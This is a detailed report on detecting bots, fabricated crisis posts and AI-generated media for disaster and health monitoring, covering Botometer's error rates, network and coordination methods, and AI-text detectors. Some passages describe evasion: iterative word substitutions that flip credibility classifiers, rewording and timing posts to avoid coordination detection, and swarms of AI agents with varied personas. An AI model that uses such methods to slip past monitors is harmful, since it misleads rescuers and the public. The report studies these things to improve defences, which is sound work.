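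Botometer is now mostly of historical interest. Since losing live access to Twitter data, it has relied on scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to the *Botometer X Python API* documentation from OSoMe, the Indiana research centre that runs it. Users can still calculate new scores if they supply the data, but they can't look up a newly opened account.

### Why half the flagged accounts can be genuine

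Suppose that 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots. A detector finds 90% of the bots (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the genuine accounts (its specificity). It flags 450 of the 500 bots, but also 475 of the 9,500 genuine accounts. Only 450 of the 925 flagged accounts, about 49%, are bots. This share is the detector's positive predictive value, and it changes greatly with the share of bots in the data:

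| Bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 76% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |

Removing the flagged accounts in the 5% example would cut the bot share from 5% to about 0.6%, but it would also remove 5% of the genuine users. Losing those users does little harm to an estimate of average public opinion if they resemble everyone else, but it isn't acceptable in a list of rescue requests, where each request may come from someone in danger.

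This filter could also prevent alerts about real outbreaks. On a quiet topic, episomer may need 11 posts to raise an alert. If ECDC used the filter and exactly 11 people posted about a real outbreak, there would be a 43% chance that the filter would remove at least one of their posts and so prevent the alert.

The flagged share is also a poor estimate of the bot share. In the example it is 9.25%, nearly twice the true figure. A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

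true bot share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The corrected estimate here is (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 5%. But the error rates have to come from the same kind of accounts as those being studied. If the detector actually flagged 8% of genuine users and the researcher still assumed 5%, the corrected estimate would be 8.4%.

### What people found when they checked

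Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, checked flagged accounts by hand. Adam Dunn and colleagues had scored about 5.1 million accounts that posted about vaccines, classed 3.8% of them as bots, and shared the list. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 121 of the flagged accounts that still existed and judged that 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. The other five, which included an automatic feed of research jobs in the Netherlands, were harmless.

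This result is compatible with quite a low error rate. If 96% of the flagged accounts were genuine, Botometer wrongly flagged about 190,000 out of five million, or less than 4%, which is better than the detector in the worked example. Nearly all the flagged accounts were human, apparently because there were very few bots to find. Gallwitz and Kreil did not check the accounts that Botometer did not flag, so the number of bots it missed is unknown.

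They also describe a study of the mask debate in which researchers labelled 500 random accounts and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) also measured missed bots in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. For three months they collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts, including national politicians and openly declared bots, which people could easily tell apart. They weighted the sample so that 15% of the accounts were bots. With a cut-off of 0.76, 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, but Botometer missed about 80% of all bots. When the human accounts belonged to German politicians, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots.

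A high cut-off therefore wrongly flags few genuine users but misses most bots. Even then, many of the flagged accounts can be genuine if bots are rare. The 59% figure implies that Botometer flagged about 2.5% of the genuine accounts. With the same error rates and a bot share of 5%, only 30% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27% of one group of declared bots scored both above and below the cut-off. The test used version 3 of Botometer. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that version 4 performed better overall but thought several of their objections still applied, including the lack of suitable training data in other languages.

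Gallwitz and Kreil object more fundamentally to using such tools to measure how common bots are. Botometer's ordinary score assumes that about half of all accounts are bots, and a second score assumes 15%, an estimate that came from an earlier version of Botometer. Choosing a cut-off amounts to choosing a different assumption, so researchers who expect many bots can find many by picking a low cut-off.

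In 2019, two researchers repeated a study which had estimated that 9.9% of German political parties' followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same Botometer cut-off score, they got 51.8%, yet none of the 109 flagged accounts they examined was a bot. Changes to Botometer may explain part of the increase. *Botometer 101* (2022), a tutorial on the tool, warns that scores from different versions are usually not comparable.

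### Which genuine users disappear

People who rarely post are especially likely to be mistaken for bots. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave any new account with a single post a score close to the maximum. One such user had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017. Someone who opens an account after an earthquake to say where she is trapped would look much the same. Botometer also tended to flag accounts that had been inactive for months, including those of most of the politicians whom Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found misclassified.

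Other users were flagged for ordinary habits, such as sharing Instagram posts or scores from a mobile game. The flagged users in the mask debate were mostly just very active. Results were worse for German accounts than for American ones. A filter could therefore remove more people in one language than in another, and a map comparing countries would then show a false difference.

The vaccine sample included a paediatric nurse practitioner in New York, a medical student in Rwanda and a public health officer in Kampala. An analyst looking for early reports of an outbreak would particularly want to hear from such people. Two other users had only reposted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog, and the appeal happened to mention vaccinations.

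### The word "earthquake"

A detector can learn quirks of its training data instead of general differences between bots and humans. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) found that a single yes-or-no question could separate bots from humans in one widely used dataset with 98% accuracy. One such question was whether the account had posted the word "earthquake".

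The genuine accounts in that dataset came from a project on social sensing of disasters. When people mentioned earthquakes, an automated account replied to ask about their situation, and the project counted those who answered as human. A detector trained on this dataset could learn to classify anyone who writes about earthquakes as human. That would hardly matter in a study of advertising, but in disaster monitoring the detector would miss the bots that cause trouble, those posting about earthquakes. Hays and colleagues did not show that any detector in use had learned this rule.

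In another dataset, a rule based on whether Twitter had verified the account was 82% accurate. That rule would be of little use on X now that people can buy verification.

The researchers then trained a model on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so random guessing gives 50%. For the dataset with the verified accounts, balanced accuracy fell from 78% on familiar data to 55%. It stayed high mainly where datasets shared accounts or came from the same research group.

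Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) replied to these critics in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They argue that Gallwitz and Kreil judged Botometer by the wrong definition, counting automatic news feeds and automatic cross-posting as human when the tool is meant to find partly automated accounts. They also object to tests on politicians, whose accounts are often run by staff, and point out that neither critique tested methods that look for groups of bots. Kai-Cheng Yang and his co-author Filippo Menczer helped develop Botometer.

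The point about groups is fair, and so is a related one about Hays and colleagues. Their test across datasets used only a few simple counts, such as followers and posts, so it is better evidence about the datasets than about a tool with 1,000 features. But the dispute over definitions does not justify the vaccine result, because 116 of the flagged accounts showed no automation. The original sample also contained 11 accounts that had since disappeared. Even if all 11 were bots, bots would make up only 16 of the 132 flagged accounts, or 12%. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser likewise checked 27 misclassified politicians and found automatic cross-posting in one.

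Both sides recommend checking a sample of the classified accounts by hand. A monitoring team could do this in a day or two and would learn its own error rates.

### A detector built for health research

*Social Bots* (2023), a practical guide to detection, advises researchers who need high accuracy to label accounts from the setting they are studying and train a classifier on them. Davoudi and colleagues did this with the accounts of people who had announced a pregnancy, training on 80% of their 8,262 labelled accounts and testing on the remaining 1,652.

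They combined Botometer's score with features that had seemed useful during the labelling, including how often an account repeated itself, how many of its posts contained links, how much it posted each day, how varied its topics were, and whether its user name contained a person's name.

| Result on the test accounts | Botometer alone | With added features |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged accounts that were bots | 28% | 68% |
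| Bots found | 54% | 72% |
| Genuine accounts flagged | 8.1% | 1.8% |
| F1 score | 0.361 | 0.700 |

The F1 score combines the first two rows, and a perfect score is 1. Retraining on Botometer's score without the new features gave an F1 of only 0.286, so the improvement came from the features.

This is a large gain from simple measures, though a third of the flagged accounts were still genuine. The classifier missed 25 bots, only one of which automatically reposted other people's messages. Most of the others were shops, forums and support groups run by people, so these figures may understate how well the classifier detects automation.

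The test accounts came from the same collection as the training accounts, so the results may not carry over to other settings, such as Bluesky posts about measles. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on later data and on another platform, because bots change and a detector may fail on new ones.

### Looking at connections

Network methods try to identify fake accounts by their connections, because even a fake account with a convincing profile can't make real people accept it as a friend. *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) describes one such method, called SybilRank. It estimates how likely a walker would be to end up at each account after starting at one known to be genuine and moving from friend to randomly chosen friend for a few steps. It treats the accounts the walker is least likely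 to reach as the most suspicious.

It does this without simulating every walk. The known genuine accounts start with a score, and at each step every account divides its score equally among its friends:

new score = sum of (each friend's score ÷ that friend's number of friends)

If a fake account is friends with only one real person, and that person has 200 friends, the account receives one two-hundredth of that person's score. The method works if fake accounts have few links to real people and many to each other. The accounts behind the Louisiana chemical hoax probably fitted this pattern, since they had few links to real people.

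In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), Yang, Wilson and colleagues tested the assumption that fake accounts, or Sybils, befriend one another. They studied Renren, then China's largest social network, which gave them data on about 660,000 Sybils it had detected and banned. More than 70% of these were not friends with any other Sybil, though the figure is 80% in one passage of the paper.

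Even the fake accounts (Sybils) that were connected to each other did not form a separate cluster. The largest connected group had 63,541 Sybils, with about 135,000 friendships among themselves and 9.8 million with other users. The links between Sybils seem to have been accidental, because they appeared at random points in each account's history. The operators' software sent friend requests to popular users, who are more likely to accept strangers, and some of those users were Sybils themselves.

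Renren had more success with behaviour that only the company could see. Users accepted 26% of friend requests from Sybil accounts, against 79% from genuine users. Sybils also sent far more requests, and their friends seldom knew one another. Simple thresholds on these three measures caught 98.7% of 1,000 Sybil accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 1,000 genuine ones. If 5% of all accounts were fake, about 91% of those flagged would be fake. Renren used a live version of the detector to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

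A health agency could not copy this method on Bluesky or X, because it can't see refused requests and users there can usually follow anyone without asking. A suspicious account's real followers are more informative than the accounts it follows, but a new genuine user may have no real followers either.

Newer methods analyze an account's profile and posts as well as its connections, and some no longer assume that fake accounts cluster together. These methods would still have trouble with the hijacked accounts in Turkey, because the real owners had made real friends and written ordinary posts for years.

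### Looking for accounts that act together

Yang, Varol and colleagues note that methods that compare accounts with one another can find bots that look genuine individually. A detector of this kind first records what each account did and when, for example as a string of letters standing for posts, replies and reposts. It then compares the accounts in pairs, looking for long identical sequences, matching texts or bursts of activity at the same moments. It links pairs that are similar enough, and an analyst examines the resulting groups. Yang, Varol and colleagues also note that comparing every pair takes a lot of computing. With 10,000 accounts, there are about 50 million pairs.

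The method doesn't require anyone to label bots in advance, and it can also catch people who run fake accounts by hand. It assumes that independent people rarely behave so similarly, but in a disaster they often do. Thousands may repost the same plea with the same hashtag within minutes because they want to help. Shibuya and Nakazato searched for near-identical posts made after the Noto earthquake and found copied pleas, but also messages of sympathy. Copying shows that a text is not new information, which helps when counting rescue requests, but it doesn't show that the accounts share an operator.

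*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* argues that published tests make detection look easier than it is because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. It proposes a harder test that compares bots with genuine users who post as often but do not coordinate. For crisis monitoring, the right comparison would be with volunteers who spread appeals during a real disaster.

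Operators can avoid detection by rewording their posts and spreading them over several hours. Small attacks are hard to find even without these tactics. Eleven accounts that each post once about an imaginary outbreak could set off an episomer alert on a quiet topic, and with only one post per account, a detector would have almost no behaviour to compare.

### Accounts run by language models

Language models can reword text with almost no effort, and automated accounts that hold conversations are now common enough for X to remove them in large numbers. In July 2026, X took down 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies and fake engagement, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). It also posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours, which *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*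 (Montti, 2026) describes as a look at how the spam evolves and how X counters it.

Automatic filters may not stop fake accounts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Wang that found evasion rates above 99% against companies' filters in controlled tests. Those tests do not show how often real operators evade these filters.

Language models can also be unreliable at spotting bots. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of Llama 3.1 on a standard dataset without giving it any examples. It found 38% of the bots, and 51% of its answers were correct overall. Llama 3.1 is an old model, and current ones would probably do better.

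An account's history may be more useful than its words for identifying fakes. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* tested this on 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts. Features of the history alone worked about as well as history and content together, and they worked just as well after the researchers rewrote the bots' posts to resemble human ones. The second result is to be expected, because rewriting a post does not change the account's history. Operators can also get accounts with a history by buying old ones. The paper mentions a grey market in aged accounts, and the operators in Turkey used old accounts too.

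*TRACE-Bot* (2026) proposes a detector that checks all of an account's posts for signs of machine-written text. Such a detector could also flag a foreign resident who uses a chatbot to translate a request for help.

AI agents could make coordination harder to detect. Filippo Menczer of OSoMe and other scientists warned in the journal *Science* about "malicious AI swarms", according to OSoMe's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). One operator could give many agents the same goal but different personalities, habits and posting times, so they would show few of the similarities that current methods look for. The concern is reasonable, but it is not evidence that a swarm has deceived a health or disaster monitor.

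### What platforms do about fake accounts

Platforms have the best evidence. They can see, for example, that one internet address has registered dozens of accounts, and can stop those accounts before they post anything.

However, identity checks are often weak. Text-message verification for 1,000 X accounts would cost about $100 at the average price the Cambridge researchers found. That may discourage a hoaxer but not a company that sells engagement. Paid verification costs more but proves only that someone paid.

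X's location labels could help an analyst notice that an account reporting illness in Ohio is based in Thailand. Such a mismatch is a reason to check the report rather than delete it, because the labels can be wrong and relatives abroad may pass on a real call for help.

The largest counts of fake accounts come from mass removals. Moon (2026) reports in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* that the accounts X linked to a foreign adversary in the summer of 2026 belonged to a Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them, or 0.1%, posted against AI data centres. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* adds that these accounts amplified posts by real US citizens, so removing the bots would have left the original posts in place. Sunil (2026) reports in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that X suspended another 13,000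 accounts, allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia, in October 2026, before the US midterm elections.

These totals do not show how accurate the removals were, because they do not count how many fake accounts remained or how many genuine users lost their accounts. Hays and colleagues note that platforms keep their detection systems secret and may have reasons to misrepresent how many bots they have. Facebook removed 1.5 billion fake accounts in six months of 2018. Even if those had been 99% of its fake accounts, about 15 million would have remained.

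Agencies would gain more from removals if platforms told them which accounts they had suspended and why. Staff could then recount past days' posts without those accounts and see which alerts disappeared. Attributing the poisoned-turkey story depended on such a list from Twitter.

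## Can a fabricated report be recognised from its text and images?

The man from Saitama who posted about a trapped family he had made up was neither a bot nor part of a network, so a search for fake accounts would probably have missed him. A reviewer would have had only his posts to judge. Software can estimate who or what wrote a post and whether the post is true, but knowing one doesn't establish the other.

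### Authorship and truth

A foreign resident's call for help can be true even if a chatbot translated it, whereas the man from Saitama apparently wrote his false posts himself. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), a test of AI-text detectors on disaster posts, adds that an AI system can accurately restate an official warning. An agency that rejected all machine-written posts would therefore lose some real calls for help and could still accept false posts written by people.

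*Health Misinformation in Social Networks* (Papanikou, Papadakos and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether a claim is true from whether it was meant to deceive. The intent behind a false report matters to the police, but a rescue crew only needs to know whether someone is at the address.

### Early credibility classifiers

Researchers tried to automate judgements of truth long before language models could write convincing posts. In *Information Credibility on Twitter*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011) collected topics that had suddenly become popular in 2010 and used software to pick out 747 that looked like news. They paid seven crowd workers per topic to read ten tweets and judge whether the news was true, and at least five had to agree.

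The researchers then trained a decision tree, which classifies items through a series of simple tests. It used the wording of the tweets, the accounts that posted them, the topic as a whole and the pattern of reposts. The tree was 86% accurate at separating topics that the workers considered almost certainly true from those they doubted, compared with about 50% for guessing. Topics looked more credible if many of the tweets contained links, if the people posting had posted a lot before and if other users had reposted the tweets widely.

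The workers gave their opinion without investigating the facts, so the tree learned to predict what readers believe. A hoax that fooled the workers would have counted as credible. The tree also rated whole topics, whereas a rescue team has to decide about a single post.

Some of these features would make real victims' posts seem less credible. The same researchers found in a 2013 follow-up, *Predicting information credibility*, that exclamation marks and first-person pronouns were more common in topics that people doubted. Someone trapped under a collapsed roof is likely to write in the first person, use exclamation marks and leave out links.

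The follow-up also produced much weaker results. On 288 topics, the best classifier was right about 62% of the time. The researchers then tried their method on tweets about the 2010 earthquake in Chile, where they could compare rumours with confirmed facts. Of 30 groups of news tweets, only three were false. The classifier found one of the three and wrongly flagged one of the 27 true ones, so it was right in 27 cases out of 30, the same score as a program that called everything true. Three false cases are far too few to show how the method would perform in the next disaster.

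Other users' reactions looked more useful. For seven false rumours from the Chilean earthquake, 54% of the tweets that the researchers classified denied the rumour and 14% questioned it. For seven confirmed facts, only 0.3% were denials. D-SUMM used the same kind of signal after the Noto earthquake. But this signal can fail completely. In Santiago, 218 tweets affirmed a false rumour of looting in parts of the city, and only two denied it.

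After Hurricane Sandy hit the United States in October 2012, Gupta, Lamba and colleagues collected 10,350 tweets that linked to eight fake pictures, including sharks in flooded streets, and 5,767 that linked to real ones. For *Faking Sandy* (2013), they trained classifiers on equal numbers of each. Classifiers that used features of the tweet, such as its length and punctuation, were about 97% accurate, the most impressive early result. Those that used features of the user, such as follower count and account age, were only 53% to 56% accurate, barely better than guessing.

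The 97% accuracy is weak evidence that the classifier can recognise new fakes. Retweets made up 86% of the tweets with fake pictures, and Gupta and colleagues divided the tweets at random into training and test sets. Copies of the same message could therefore appear in both, so the classifier only had to recognise text it had already seen. They acknowledge that the similarity between tweets may explain their accuracy. They did not analyse the pictures. A fairer test would have kept all the tweets about one picture out of the training data.

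The poor result for user features is easier to believe. Thousands of ordinary people shared the pictures, so their accounts looked like anyone else's.

### Can software tell who wrote a disaster post?

Software has become good at recognising requests for rescue. Zhou and Zhan cite VictimFinder, a classifier that identified such requests from Hurricane Harvey with an F1 score of 0.919. With CrisisFake, they tested whether a detector of machine-written text could keep fabricated requests out of such a system.

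They began with 3,000 real posts from nine disasters, including Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, earthquakes in California, Mexico and the Philippines, and a train crash in Canada. For each post they made three more versions, for a total of 12,000 texts:

- The original is the human post, with links and user names masked.
- The proofread version has only its spelling, grammar and punctuation corrected by a language model, which left about half of the posts unchanged.
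- The factual AI version comes from a model that saw only a list of facts from the original, such as an earthquake's location, its magnitude and the number of deaths.
- The emotional AI version adds a short expression of fear, sadness, anger or hope to the factual one.

The generator was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained further on disaster posts. They counted the original and proofread versions as human and the other two as AI-written.

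The detector Fast-DetectGPT measures whether the words in a text are about as predictable as those a language model would generate. Binoculars measures how poorly one model predicts a text, relative to how poorly it predicts a second model's predictions. A "judge" is a language model instructed to answer "human" or "AI". Zhou and Zhan ran these three methods with models from up to five families, 14 combinations in all, and also tested OSM-Det, a classifier that other researchers had trained on social media posts.

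They compared the detectors by AUROC, the same measure as Botometer's AUC. Here it is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI-written text higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a value below that means the detector tends to rate human posts as more machine-like than AI-written ones.

For a practical test, the researchers chose cut-offs using posts from other disasters, aiming to flag no more than 5% of human posts. They then applied these cut-offs to the 12,000 texts:

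| Detector | AUROC | AI-written posts flagged | Human posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, five models | 0.421 to 0.517 | 1.5% to 3.3% | 1.6% to 3.3% |
| Binoculars, five models | 0.417 to 0.492 | 1.6% to 3.2% | 1.4% to 2.9% |
| Language model as judge, four models | 0.402 to 0.517 | 0.8% to 3.6% | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| OSM-Det as released | 0.521 | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| OSM-Det after retraining | 0.817 | 28.1% | 1.7% |

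None of the 14 untuned combinations was useful in practice. The one that caught the most AI-written posts caught 3.6% of them and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the human-written ones. In a set of 1,000 posts, 100 of them AI-written, it would flag about four AI-written posts and 50 human-written ones. Looser cut-offs did not help. One judge caught 99.7% of the AI-written posts but also flagged 99.8% of the human-written ones.

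Short posts contain little evidence that a detector can use. The original posts averaged about 15 words, and in 7% of the sets the proofread human post and the factual AI post were identical. No detector that reads only the text could classify both of these identical posts correctly.

### Why retraining seemed to work

The last row of the table looks much better. The researchers kept most of OSM-Det unchanged and trained a new final step on labelled posts from 23 other disasters. Among the same 1,000 posts, this version would flag about 28 of the 100 AI-written ones and only 15 of the 900 human ones, which a busy reviewer might find useful.

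But much of the improvement came from accidents in how the researchers made the dataset. The generator sometimes produced fake user names, and when the researchers deleted these, they left behind a stray "RT", the old marker for a retweet. It appeared in 10.8% of the AI-written posts and almost none of the human ones. About 43% of the original posts mentioned another user, compared with 6% of the AI-written ones. A dash was also a strong sign that a post was one of the emotional versions.

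Zhou and Zhan looked for such clues by building a simple classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length and the presence of a hashtag or a stray "RT". It separated original human posts from factual AI posts with an AUROC of 0.784, while the retrained OSM-Det reached only 0.733 on the same comparison. When they removed the surface clues and trained OSM-Det again, its AUROC fell to 0.594, which eliminated about 60% of its advantage over chance (0.5).

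Across all four versions, the AUROC fell less, from 0.817 to 0.735, possibly because the emotional phrases followed patterns that a classifier could still learn. A hoaxer would have no reason to leave the same clues, so a detector trained on them would probably do worse in a real disaster. The dataset in which the word "earthquake" marked an account as human had a similar flaw.

The retrained detector could not distinguish original posts from proofread ones (AUROC 0.504), so victims who only correct their spelling would run little extra risk of rejection. The study did not test translation, which changes far more of the text.

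All six combinations that used Llama or Gemma models with the strict cut-offs flagged a smaller share of the emotional AI posts than of the factual ones. Fast-DetectGPT with Gemma, for example, flagged 3.0% of the factual posts and 1.1% of the emotional ones. An invented plea for help would probably be emotional, so it might be even harder to catch than a plain machine-written update.

Both the generator and the judges were small models, well behind the best available in 2026. A stronger judge might detect more, but a stronger generator would also leave fewer traces. Better detection of AI-written text would still not solve the main problem, which is recognising invented disasters. The 6,000 AI-written posts in CrisisFake restated facts from real posts, so a perfect detector would have flagged them all without finding any invented disasters.

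### Small changes in wording

A classifier that looks for doubtful claims instead of machine authorship has a different weakness, because someone may be able to get a rejected text past it by changing a few words or characters. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) tested how easily this could be done in four tasks: recognising one-sided news, propaganda, false factual claims and rumours on Twitter.

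In one study, software made one small change after another to a text, checked the classifier's score each time and stopped when the decision flipped. In one case, replacing a single word changed a verdict of "propaganda", given with 95% certainty, to "not propaganda". On average, one of the eight automated methods changed the decision for 90% of the news articles, 83% of the factual claims and 62% of the rumours.

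Some of these successes were not real, because the new wording changed the meaning. The researchers read 80 of the best-scoring examples and judged that about 82% kept the original meaning, or enough of it. Rumours did worst, with eight of 20 failing this check. They were also the hardest to attack, partly because each example was a thread of many posts and changing one might not be enough, a protection that a single plea for rescue lacks.

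Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On factual claims, the best attack did 27% better against Gemma 7B, the largest model tested, than against the much older and smaller BERT. All of these models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that being more accurate did not make a model more resistant to attack.

The attacks also needed many attempts, about 150 for each factual claim and 860 for each rumour thread. Most of the methods relied on seeing the classifier's score after every attempt, so an agency would make such attacks much harder by keeping its classifier private. A hoaxer could still learn something from a public map by posting several versions of a plea and watching which appeared.

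### Generated and recycled images

Pictures and video can make a false report more convincing, but they also give a reviewer more to check. On 26 August 2026, flash floods and mudslides in Nepal killed at least 616 people. According to Borkotoky (2026), in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake*, the debris reached the valley floor at about 8:30 a.m., and the first misattributed video was online by lunchtime.

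Atkinson, in *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* (2026), a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, examined three of the false clips, and each needed a different check:

- A wave hitting a village street was AI-generated. A man in the crowd briefly split into two people, buildings turned into boulders, and Google's software found SynthID, an invisible watermark that marks AI-made content.
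- A jet bombing a dam supposedly showed what had caused the flood. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, found that the clip had been online since at least May.
- An elephant rescuing a man from floodwater was not filmed in Nepal. An Indian news outlet had posted the footage on 9 August and said it came from Assam.

The elephant clip shows that for video too, knowing whether AI made it doesn't settle whether the claim made with it is true. Nothing suggests that AI made the clip, so a perfect detector of AI video would have passed it even though the claim about Nepal was false.

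A search for earlier copies can also catch generated material that has been posted before. In September 2026, people shared a video that supposedly showed the eye of Hurricane Polo from a plane window. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced it to an Instagram account that had posted it in October 2025 and was labelled as AI-generated. The method fails for a newly generated picture, because there is no earlier copy to find.

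Fabricated disaster reports are now common. *AI’s latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* (Vargas, 2026) describes generated and recycled videos of disasters in Venezuela and China, posted to attract views. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) reports a series of invented severe weather warnings, each aimed at a single US state. Such a warning could add to a count of severe weather posts for that state, especially if worried residents repeated it.

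People cannot reliably tell generated pictures from real ones. Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, asked more than 50,000 people to judge 450 generated and 149 real images. Their accuracy depended on the complexity of the scene, the kinds of flaws in the image, how long they could look at it and whether the generated images had been hand-picked. A hoaxer can generate dozens of pictures and post only the best, and a duty officer may have only a few seconds to check each one. The generated images came from 2024 models, so visible flaws are probably a weaker guide now.

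Automatic detectors often rely on patterns too fine for people to see, but social media platforms compress images, which can erase these patterns. *TrueFake* (2025) presents a collection of 600,000 real and generated images, 180,000 of which its creators shared through social platforms, so that researchers can measure how much accuracy detectors lose. The paper reports that earlier studies found a significant loss. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026), which describes a competition between detectors, warns that people and many older detection methods routinely fail to recognise the output of modern generators.

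Fact-checkers use AI-detection tools, but seldom alone. In Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) on the Nepal floods, one tool rated a clip as 97.2% likely to be AI-generated, and the fact-checker also pointed to visible glitches. The percentage is the tool's own score and doesn't measure how often it wrongly flags real footage that was filmed in the rain and then compressed by a platform.

Episomer counts words, so a fake flood video could affect its results only through the text people post with or about the video. Fake images could more directly affect software that estimates damage from photographs. *AI and Generative AI Transforming Disaster Management* (2025) warns that they could send resources to the wrong place and even cause deaths, though there appears to be no documented case of this.

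### Signed records of origin

A reviewer could look for proof of where a file came from instead of looking for signs of forgery. A camera or program can attach a digitally signed record of when and how it made the file. If someone later alters the file or the record, the signature no longer matches.

A signed record could have exposed the elephant clip immediately if it had included the date and place of filming. Such a record does not show whether a caption is true, because a person can take a genuine photograph of a staged scene. Most important, the lack of a record proves very little, since a victim's old phone may be unable to create one and a platform may remove it when processing the file.

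Watermarks, too, are more informative when present than when absent. The SynthID watermark found in the village clip was strong evidence that AI had made it, but its absence would have been weak evidence that the clip was real. As Zhou and Zhan note, watermarks work only if the companies that make the generators cooperate, and editing or paraphrasing can weaken them. A text watermark would also appear in a genuine call for help that a chatbot had translated.

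A label identifying a video as AI-generated can be lost when someone reposts the video on another platform. On 30 November 2026, an X user posted a video of floods in downtown San Francisco as if it were real. The video had appeared on TikTok with a label saying that AI had made it, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), but anyone who saw it only on X would have missed the label. The fact-checkers found no established news outlet reporting a flood there.

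### What a reviewer can use

Content checks are most useful when they give a reviewer something specific to follow up. Software can group near-identical pleas so that a reviewer reads the story only once. It can extract an address and check whether it exists, which is how NHK exposed the false plea from Kumamoto in 2026. It can also search for earlier copies of a picture and report any watermark or signed record. The reviewer can then see the reason for each warning and judge whether it is sound.

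A writing-style score gives the reviewer much less to follow up. Papanikou and colleagues cite research suggesting that information about users and how a post spreads is more helpful for informal health posts than for formal medical texts, where language offers better clues. Most calls for help are short and informal. Zhou and Zhan would allow an AI-text detector as one uncertain signal for sorting posts, provided its users have tested the cut-off on other disasters, can see how uncertain the result is and can leave a case undecided.

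Figures from Noto show why a detector of AI-generated text is unsuitable as an automatic gate for rescue reports. NICT's sample contained 1,091 such reports, of which staff judged 104 false. If the other 987 were genuine, the retrained version of OSM-Det would have wrongly rejected about 17 of them at the error rate it had in CrisisFake. At its original setting, OSM-Det flagged 37.8% of human posts, and at that rate it would have rejected about 370 of the genuine reports. Neither version would necessarily have caught many of the 104 false reports, because there is no evidence that a language model wrote them.

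A wrong score does less harm if it only moves a post down the queue, but the delay can still be dangerous when people are waiting for rescue. An agency could limit the delay by setting a maximum waiting time, after which a person must read the post whatever its score.

Checking specific details is safer than scoring style, but it is better at refuting a report than confirming it. An address that doesn't exist is good evidence that something is wrong, although a panicking victim may have mistyped it. A real address doesn't confirm a report, because someone inventing one can copy an address from a map, as the man from Saitama did.

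## Can a system weigh its sources so that fake accounts count for little?

A report of a collapsed house is more convincing if several people make it, but how much more depends on how reliable they are, which a monitoring system seldom knows. Truth discovery methods estimate that reliability from the reports alone. They give more weight to sources whose claims appear true, and treat claims as more likely to be true when sources with more weight make them. Because each estimate depends on the other, the software starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the results barely change.

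### Estimating sources and claims together

*On Truth Discovery in Social Sensing* (Wang, Kaplan and colleagues, 2012) uses expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure. The only input is a table of which source made which claim. For each source, the software estimates a, the probability that the source reports a claim if the claim is true, and b, the probability that it does so if the claim is false. It also estimates d, the share of all claims that are true.

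The expectation step uses these numbers to calculate how likely each claim is to be true. It starts with the odds d ÷ (1 − d) and multiplies them by a ÷ b for every source that made the claim, and by (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b) for every source that did not. The maximisation step then takes these probabilities as correct and updates the numbers. For each source, it sets a to the share of the true claims that the source reported and b to the share of the false claims that it reported. It sets d to the average probability. The two steps repeat.

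Suppose four people post about a flood and make six claims between them. Only the first four are true.

| Claim | Reported by | Chance of being true, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge closed | Ann, Ben | 72% | 76% | 98% |
| School flooded | Ann, Cara | 72% | 76% | 98% |
| Main road blocked | Ben, Cara | 68% | 80% | 99% |
| Gas leak | Ann | 51% | 61% | 83% |
| Dam burst | Dan | 46% | 30% | 1% |
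| Looting at market | Dan | 46% | 30% | 1% |

Wang and colleagues first set a to the share of all claims that the source reported, and b to half of that. The starting value of d is random, and here it is 0.5, which gives even odds. Because a is twice b, each report doubles the odds in the first round, while silence lowers them. Ann's report of a gas leak doubles the odds, and the silence of each of the other three multiplies them by 0.8, which gives odds of 1.02, or a probability of 51%. Dan's report of a burst dam ends up slightly lower because Ann, who reports more than the others, did not mention it.

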